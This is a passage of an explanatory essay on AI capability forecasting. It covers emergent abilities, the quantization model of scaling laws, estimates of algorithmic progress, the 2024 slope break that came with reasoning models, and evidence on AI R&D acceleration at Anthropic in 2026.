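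More recent work looks for a cause inside the models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects sudden gains to attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model uses for a prediction. Models learn these patterns abruptly and at random times, but larger models learn them sooner on average. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed sharply together in small language models, and interprets this as a real reorganisation.

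The scoring explanation has also become stronger. The original formula fails when a model always picks its most likely token, as many do in practice, because the correct token then has to rank first, not just be probable. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) covers this case with a smooth power law for how highly the correct token ranks. Multiplying this over a long answer again gives an S-shaped curve that resembles emergence.

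*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which changes in behaviour reflect new internal mechanisms. This is closer to Schaeffer and colleagues' original reply than its reputation suggests, because they explicitly did not rule out emergent abilities. Many of the famous jumps between model sizes rest on strict scoring and few data points. The evidence for real jumps comes largely from repeated measurements during training, often of small models.

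### The quantization model

Even if many skills do arrive suddenly, the smooth scaling law still needs an explanation. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues provides one, in which the law is the sum of many sudden gains. It rests on three hypotheses:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not.
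2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. Larger models get further down the same list.
3. The frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law.

Number the quanta from the most to the least often needed. The share of tokens that need quantum k is then

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) ÷ ζ

where ζ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. The simplest version assumes that each token depends on a single quantum. The loss on such a token is b before the model learns the quantum and a lower number, a, afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of

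L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens for which the model still lacks the skill. For large n, it is close to the area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, divided by ζ. That area is n^(−α) ÷ α, so

L ≈ a + (b − a) ÷ (αζ) × n^(−α)

The part of the loss that a model can still remove is therefore a power law in the number of quanta it has learned. The table shows this for α = 1, where the second quantum is needed a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often.

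| Quanta learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Tokens that the next quantum helps | Fall in the removable loss from the next quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.50% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.0060% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.00006% | 0.1% |

From the second row onwards, ten times as many quanta leave about a tenth of the removable loss, so the curve is a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. Each new quantum also removes a smaller share of the removable loss that remains. After n quanta, the next one removes about α/n of it. After a thousand quanta the curve looks smooth, but anyone who needs the thousand-and-first skill still sees it go from absent to fully present in one step.

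The number of quanta a model learns, n, depends on its size, its data and its training steps. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, N, and the removable loss falls as N^(−α). Data can be the limit instead. Suppose a model needs at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it. With D examples in total, the rarest quantum it learns satisfies D × p_n = τ, so n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The removable loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), more slowly than with model size. Training steps give the same exponent as data if rarer quanta take proportionally longer to learn.

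Under this model, performance on a task improves gradually if the quanta it needs are spread out along the list, and suddenly if it needs only one quantum or several that are close together. In principle, researchers could forecast a new ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text.

### Testing the model on puzzles and on text

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial problem with the structure the theory requires. Each input is a string of 600 zeros and ones. The first 500 digits contain a single 1, whose position selects one of 500 tasks. In each task, a network has to work out whether three particular digits among the last 100 have an odd or even sum. The kth most common task occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), so α is 0.4 and the most common task appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

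Small neural networks behaved much as the theory predicts. Total loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training time. On any one task, the network made no visible progress at first, and then its loss suddenly dropped, usually earlier for common tasks than for rare ones. Not all the rates matched the theory, which predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps. The measured exponent was about 0.45, because rare tasks took less extra time than expected. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it can't show that ordinary text has the same structure, because the experiment's data was designed to have it.

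Michaud and colleagues studied text using Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit. The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, while the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, but concede that it may be simpler to assume learning is gradual. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

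They then tried to identify individual quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with over 90% confidence and grouped those for which training would adjust the same parameters in similar ways. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. If the theory is right and each group is one quantum, group sizes should fall off with an exponent of −1.08, but the measured exponent was −1.24.

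Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible. But the test is weak, because an exponent of −1.24, give or take 0.2, allows values of α from 0.04 to 0.44. Those values correspond to scaling laws from half as steep as the measured one to five times as steep. When they applied the method to the puzzle, where they knew the true exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

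Later studies support parts of the model. The 2026 work on attention patterns concludes that abrupt learning of many small patterns can add up to a smooth loss curve. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerge in a stable order across different families of models, as one would expect if they all work through roughly the same list. But these findings do not establish that the units are indivisible. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that one can't tell from a sudden improvement on a task whether a model has learned one reusable skill or several partial ones.

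The order of learning may also depend on more than frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at regular intervals, so loss falls as fast with training steps as with model size. The paper presents this as one useful simplification, not a full description of how models learn.

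### The same result for networks trained by gradient descent

The quantization model assumes that networks learn separate skills in a fixed order. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that something very similar happens in a simple network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps that reduce error.

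In the set-up Ren and colleagues studied, the correct answer is a sum of many features of the input, and the p-th feature has a weight proportional to p^(−β). The network has to learn the features from random inputs and their correct answers. The researchers showed that it makes almost no progress on a feature until a particular time and then learns nearly all of it within a short interval. Learning the p-th feature takes time proportional to p^β, so the network learns features with smaller weights later.

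The sudden change comes from feedback during training. At first, a neuron (one of the network's basic units) points in a random direction and barely overlaps with any feature. The more it overlaps with a feature, the faster training turns it towards that feature. In the proof's simplest case, the formula for the waiting time implies that the overlap grows at a rate proportional to its cube. An overlap that starts at 1% takes 75% of the waiting time to reach 2%. It reaches 4% after 94% of the time and 8% after 98%, and the rest of the growth happens in the last 2%. The overlap passes through every intermediate value, but a graph of it would look like a step.

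The total is still smooth. By time t, the network has learned about n = t^(1/β) features. Each missing feature adds the square of its weight to the error, so the remaining error is proportional to

(n+1)^(−2β) + (n+2)^(−2β) + … ∝ n^(1−2β) = t^((1−2β)/β)

If β is 1, for example, the error falls in proportion to 1/t. This continues until the network runs out of neurons to assign to new features.

The proof goes further than the argument of Michaud and colleagues because it doesn't assume that the network learns each feature separately. All the neurons train together and can compete for the same feature, so Ren and colleagues had to show that this interference stays small. Their result depends on idealised conditions. The inputs are random numbers instead of text, the features don't overlap, and the input has many more dimensions than there are features. The network also has only two layers,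 far fewer than a language model.

### Google DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

If models learn skills suddenly but their average performance improves smoothly, it matters whether the risk depends on individual skills or on the average. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The plan relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, data and research effort increase.

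The assumption allows developers to test safety measures on existing models and prepare for abilities they can foresee. Without it, they would have to be ready for arbitrarily powerful systems at any time. Shah and colleagues accept some surprises, provided these are not too large, frequent or general. For instance, a model shouldn't go from incapable to reliable on a task in one step, and a sudden gain should affect only a narrow ability, so that weaknesses elsewhere still limit what the model can do.

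They assume that progress is smooth relative to research effort, not calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, capabilities might leap within months, but research effort would have leapt too, so the assumption would still hold. Safety researchers would then need AI to speed up their own work to the same degree. Measuring progress against effort makes the assumption easier to defend but much less reassuring for institutions that work at human speed.

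Like Christiano, Shah and colleagues expect few large jumps in a crowded field, and they cite the AI Impacts survey in support. Their reasoning is that a breakthrough in one part of a problem usually leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. They also rely on results from broad tests:

- One study could predict scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power.
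- Another predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the target model.
- A third found that a single measure of general ability, calculated from eight benchmarks, rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of training compute.

Jumps on particular tasks do occur, but Shah and colleagues found that most reported cases involve gains of no more than 50 percentage points, and that in only a few did a model go from chance to over 90%. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models. In both cases training compute had increased roughly tenfold or more, so a model of intermediate size might have shown intermediate results.

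Of the arguments for future jumps, Shah and colleagues take thresholds most seriously. Reasoning might, for example, have to reach a certain level of coherence before it is useful for long tasks, and many abilities would then appear together. Wei and colleagues found a similar threshold with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. It helped only models above a certain size. Shah and colleagues reply that average performance with this method still rises smoothly, and that the apparent threshold is just the point where it overtakes ordinary prompting. They add that thresholds are common in other fields but large jumps are rare, so they expect thresholds to have minimal effect.

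That last inference is hasty. Thresholds rarely cause large jumps, but they account for several of those that have happened, including the first non-stop Atlantic flight and the intercontinental missile. The evidence better supports the claim that such a jump in AI is unlikely than the claim that its effect would be small.

Shah and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that people usually care whether a model can complete a whole task, not how many of its steps are right, so smooth progress on a technical measure is little comfort. In the 50-step example, a developer who tested only for complete success would see a rate of 0.5% and might reasonably judge the model harmless, though a tenfold reduction in errors would raise that rate to 60%. Counting errors would have given the developer some warning, but researchers often find the right thing to count only after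 the jump. For some tasks, such as writing a working program, there may be no obvious substitute for the pass rate.

A dangerous ability can improve sharply while barely changing an average over many subjects, so broad averages do not remove this difficulty. The requirement that sudden gains stay narrow helps if an attack needs many different abilities, but it helps less if a model already has all but one of them.

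Abilities can also change without a larger model. Most studies of emergence keep the prompts and supporting software fixed to isolate the effect of size. Shah and colleagues warn that someone outside the company could discover a better way to use a model already on sale, which would give many users abilities that nobody had tested for safety. They also accept that a new training method could start its own scaling law at a higher level than the old one, but think a large jump of this kind is unlikely. Reasoning models may be an example of a new scaling law, because Epoch AI's best fits placed them on a higher and steeper line than other models.

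## From the transformer to reasoning models: which inventions changed the trend

A scaling law describes models that share a design and a training method, but researchers keep changing both. Two changes that stand out are the transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the design behind nearly all large language models, and reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024. Many smaller changes came between them. A few large inventions can produce the same long-run trend as many small ones, so distinguishing the two cases requires working out how much each invention contributed.

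### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs to reach a fixed result. If the best methods of one year need 10^24 operations to reach a certain score and the next year's need a quarter of that, progress was 4x in a year. Anson Ho notes in a newsletter post for Epoch AI that the term is slightly misleading, because better training data also reduces the compute needed.

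The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x. Growth in training compute contributed more to performance over the same period than better algorithms did.

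Ho also led the 2025 study that introduced the method behind the ECI. There, Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress with the formula

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for the best models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much capability through compute alone, a company would need e^(0.297/0.168) times as much compute, or about 6x.

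The result depends heavily on k. A lower k means that extra compute helps less, so the method attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and progress of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability and fits a line to the successive records for that level. Across levels, the median rate is a 16-fold drop in required compute each year. An average that gives some levels more weight, based on judgment, is about 60-fold.

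| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x, and 1.5x to 64x with later data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI, records from 2023 to 2025 | 16x or 60x | 2x to 200x, around a best guess of 20x |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, including all stages of training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The high estimates partly measure how quickly other developers catch up. Once a large model exists, a company can train a small one on its answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Such a model looks efficient because the estimates leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

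Records are also very sensitive to individual models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. The evidence supports a several-fold improvement per year, but not any particular number.

### Putting old components back

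At 10x a year, methods would become a million times as efficient in six years. Ho finds that hard to believe, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart and don't look very different in design. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the gains by replacing modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer one at a time, mostly with older alternatives. They retrained the model each time and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

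| Component | Modern and older versions | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | Before each main calculation instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Positional encoding, which represents the order of tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44x |
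| Activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment | Several common versions | Under 1.05x |

The gains were small, and they overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with the older version of every component in the table except the optimiser. Multiplying the separate gains implied that it would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Removing inventions one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than in the original car.

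They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. At this small scale, the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data and other inventions they had not tested brought the total to about 76x. The 2024 estimate implies roughly 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, so most of that progress remained unexplained.

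### Inventions that save more at larger scale

The missing progress could exist only at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each type. With C for training compute, and leaving out the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found

transformer loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. To reach the same loss as a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in C.

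In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29x at a loss of 2.5. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the components invented after 2017 seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

A correction to how companies divided their compute between larger models and more data also mattered more at larger scale. A scaling law published in 2020 implied that, with ten times as much compute, developers should make a model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, a study known as Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow about equally. The earlier advice wasted little compute on small models, but for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, it required 3.7 times as much compute as necessary. The same calculation gives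 a factor of about 7 for a run of 10^23 operations.

The table shows how Gundlach and colleagues divide the progress up to 2023, with shares on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Efficiency gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other inventions counted | 2.6x | 12% |
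| Total | About 3,360x | 100% |

On these figures, progress in language models was far more concentrated than progress in steam engines, where Watt's condenser supplied about a fifth of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, inventions they did not count and errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on an extrapolation over roughly a 100,000-fold range of compute. Ho criticised this extrapolation when discussing an earlier version of the study. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations, the total gain can be anywhere from 485x to about 36,000x. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most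 of the gain throughout that range, so the ranking is more reliable than the total. But researchers have spent much less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1x a year. At that pace, the rounded exponents above imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 70% a year, while Gundlach and colleagues calculate 63%. At 63%, an advantage of 100x would become about 1,150x in five years without any new invention. A researcher who compared each year's best model with an LSTM would record five years of smooth exponential progress in algorithms.

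The choice of comparison matters just as much for later inventions. A mixture-of-experts model is a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token, which saves up to about half of the training compute. If companies train such models with ever larger budgets, the models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2x relative to an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress measured against the transformer is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with the transformer shows how little the methods have changed since it was invented.

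The transformer was a step change in design, but its benefits arrived gradually because companies increased their compute gradually. If compute stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too, even though past data would show an unbroken exponential trend.

Important inventions may also be hard to recognise early. Epoch AI puts the transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale, and notes that some inventions that depend on compute bring almost no benefit, or even do harm, when models are small. A company might discard such an idea after a small-scale test. This weakens Christiano's argument that a crowded field leaves no large gains undiscovered, because companies can only compete for gains that their experiments are large enough to detect.

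### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tested this possibility in September 2026 for the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections range from OpenWebText, which contains web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from the whole web.

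They trained models with different combinations of recipe and data, using up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by 12x over the six years, and better recipes by 3.7x. The data did not improve steadily. Models trained on The Pile scored much lower than models trained on OpenWebText, although The Pile is newer and more varied.

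The two gains would multiply to 44x if they were independent. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent but measured a combined gain of only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. That looks more like the overlap Gundlach and colleagues found. It is also much slower than 3x a year, perhaps because the models were too small to benefit from inventions that depend on scale.

The comparison begins in 2019, so its starting point already includes the transformer. It confirms that later design changes saved little compute in small models, but it doesn't show that design matters less than data in large ones. Patel and Han point out that many design changes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test at a fixed small scale cannot measure. They also suspect that carefully selecting data helps small models most, since large ones have enough capacity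 to learn from almost anything.

### The break in slope in 2024

These studies mostly concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models, the next large invention, changed what happens after pretraining. OpenAI released its first, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, and the trend in AI capabilities became steeper at around that time. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, although it warns that data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also reports that the growth rate of METR's time horizon increased by 40% in October 2024.

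The arrival of reasoning models also brought a jump, but a small one by the standards of the AI Impacts survey. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 2.16 less than three months later. Capability had been rising by 0.352 a year, so the gain equalled about a year of earlier progress. Subtracting the time between the two models leaves a jump of about nine months, compared with the ten years the survey required for even a moderate discontinuity.

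The jump looks larger when measured in compute. Ho and a co-author estimated that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. At 4.1x a year, training compute would take about 20 months to grow that much. Reasoning models also cost much more to run, which a comparison of training compute doesn't count.

The ECI appears to speed up five months before the first reasoning model came out, which makes it hard to attribute the whole break to reasoning models. The method may partly explain the early date, because a line that can bend but not jump fits a sudden rise best if it starts to bend beforehand. The method behind the ECI's April date also often finds breaks in artificial data that contain none. A test that allows jumps as well as bends is therefore more informative.

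### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

One of the eight curves that Epoch AI compared in April 2026 can jump as well as bend. In the formulas, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers that a computer adjusts to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, fitted to reasoning models and other models separately | A possible jump and a new pace |
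| Line with at most one break | a + bt, with a different slope after some date | A new pace |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | A rising pace, since p is above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
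| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | A pace that becomes infinite on a fixed date |

Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on that measure already means a constant doubling time.

A flexible curve can nearly always match past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions missed the later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison until no data remained. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off. To see which rankings were uncertain, Epoch AI dropped individual data points and checked whether a different curve then scored best.

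Two separate lines gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, which suggests that reasoning models brought both a jump in level and a change in slope. The next-best trend shapes predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

The winning curve also benefited somewhat from hindsight. It divides models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones, a distinction few forecasters would have made before September 2024. The test shows that this division describes the change well, but no curve in the list could have predicted the invention of reasoning models. The label is also imprecise, because over the same few months companies put more computing power into answering each question and used more reinforcement learning, and the data can't separate these changes.

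WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration, possibly because it strictly limits attempts and tools, and companies have not been training models for such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

Epoch AI's most important reservation is that the three measures that show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately focused on them. Progress may not have sped up in work where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. Because all three measures rely heavily on the same kind of task, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

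### Two S-curves that multiply

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, accept that reasoning models caused the recent gains but draw the opposite conclusion about the future. In their model, two technologies contribute to the time horizon:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. "Base" stands for everything except reasoning, such as model size and data. Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1 over time. The two contributions multiply because reasoning helps more when the base model is better.

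The product of base capability and reasoning can look exponential even though both are approaching a limit. In this made-up example, base capability levels off after year 4, while reasoning starts late and eventually multiplies the total by 16.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base capability | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Multiplier from reasoning | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 14.2 |
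| Time horizon | 12 | 30 | 63 | 125 | 246 | 480 | 835 | 1,189 | 1,418 |
| Growth on the year before | – | 2.4x | 2.1x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 1.7x | 1.4x | 1.2x |

Someone with data only up to year 5 would see the time horizon double almost every year and have little reason to expect a slowdown. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of any number of evenly spaced S-curves behaves similarly. It keeps growing until the last curve passes its midpoint, then levels off unless another invention adds a new curve. A long trend would depend on a supply of new technologies, as with successive S-curves in computing.

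The model was fitted to METR's data on 15 record-setting AI models up to November 2025. The fit put the midpoint for base capability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then levels off. It also fitted the existing data better than METR's curve, with a mean squared error of 204 against 340.

That comparison is not a fair test, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Their model has more adjustable parameters, and they judged it on the same data they fitted it to. The measure of error also favours curves that match the few longest time horizons, whereas METR fitted its trend on a logarithmic scale, where short horizons count as much as long ones.

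The data don't determine the turning point well. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve, which had an even lower error of 27 and put the midpoint in June 2025, a year before the midpoint of the reasoning curve. Until growth has clearly slowed, data contain very little information about where an S-curve will level off. Ge and colleagues concede that they built the eventual plateau into the model, and they describe their forecast as a plausible alternative to METR's, not a refutation.

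### Which reading has done better

The readings make different predictions. If progress follows two separate lines, it should continue at the pace set by reasoning models until something else changes it. If it follows a smoothly accelerating curve, the pace should keep rising. The multiplicative model implies a slowdown from the middle of 2026.

The steady pace has held on the ECI so far. The best model's score rose from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. The rate was about 15 points a year in both intervals. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to all the record-setting models since o1-mini has a slope of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

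This favours a break in slope over continuous acceleration, although individual scores are uncertain by several points, which is enough to hide a mild change of pace. The gap between the two slopes may also exaggerate what reasoning contributes, since companies probably put less effort into non-reasoning models once reasoning had proved effective. A single score also hides differences between a model's abilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

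The single S-curve already looks wrong. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its midpoint, so if the midpoint was in June 2025, the time horizon could at most double from its level then. But the ECI has risen 16 points since GPT-5, which corresponds to about three doublings of the time horizon if the old relationship between the two measures still holds.

It is too early to judge the version with two curves, because by September 2026 its forecast had differed from METR's for only about two months. In that version, reasoning and base capability can each at most double after June 2026, so the time horizon can't grow more than fourfold. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would pass that limit by about February 2027. Checking this will require longer tasks than METR's, which were already nearly too easy for the best models in early 2026. Even then, a supporter could attribute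 continued growth to another invention, so the test is fair only if people agree beforehand on what would count as a new invention.

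## Claude Mythos and the 2026 acceleration at Anthropic

Across all companies, the ECI scores of the best models have risen at a steady pace since late 2024, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to have sped up separately. By most estimates, its models have improved much faster since October 2025 than before. In April 2026 it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of models above Opus, previously its largest. Observers have variously interpreted Mythos as a sudden jump, an ordinary point on the old trend, and part of a new, faster trend.

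### Mythos Preview on four measures

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. It gave no upper figure because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon was doubling every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, it would have grown to between 14 and 17 hours by the time METR tested Mythos. The result therefore fits the trend, but it would fit a tenfold jump equally well.

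The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, got a clearer result on its cyber-security tasks, where Mythos Preview scored above trend. But hacking is a narrow field, and narrow measures jump more than broad ones. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about rapid AI progress, called Mythos close to trend on the broader ECI.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 shortly after Mythos, it fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate. Most people who follow the field would call that a jump, although the threshold in the AI Impacts survey was ten years of progress.

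Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the same line, within the margin of error. If better research methods had produced the whole gain at Mythos, Opus 4.7 should have benefited from them too. Its score near the line suggests that much of the gain came from a bigger model, and a company gets that gain only once when it adds a larger size to its range.

In May 2026, Benjamin Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the apparent acceleration could be due to a single data point, from a model with unusually large training compute. This was hard to refute with the evidence available that spring.

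Todd also shows how a total's growth can speed up even when none of its parts is growing faster than before. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. The industry's best ECI score can change pace in the same way when a different company takes the lead.

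### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published much better evidence on 5 November 2026, after an investigation inside the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. The investigation involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

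The investigators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, headcount, internal surveys and records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, according to a summary quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more.) Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

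METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

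METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause because it is confident that no such change occurred. This may answer only part of Todd's objection, since a company's training compute can stay on its usual path while one model gets an unusually large share. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on METR's data, dprkay (2026) is unsure whether METR's statement excludes a jump at Mythos or only a faster rise afterwards. dprkay suggests that if Mythos was on trend for compute, the next two Opus models may have been well below trend.

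### Released and unreleased models

Whether Mythos was a one-time jump or part of a faster trend depends on the progress that followed it. The table shows four possible histories, using round numbers close to Anthropic's. The old pace is 14 points a year, and any jump at Mythos is 6 points.

| Points gained since October 2025 | April 2026 (Mythos) | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 7 | 10.5 | 14 |
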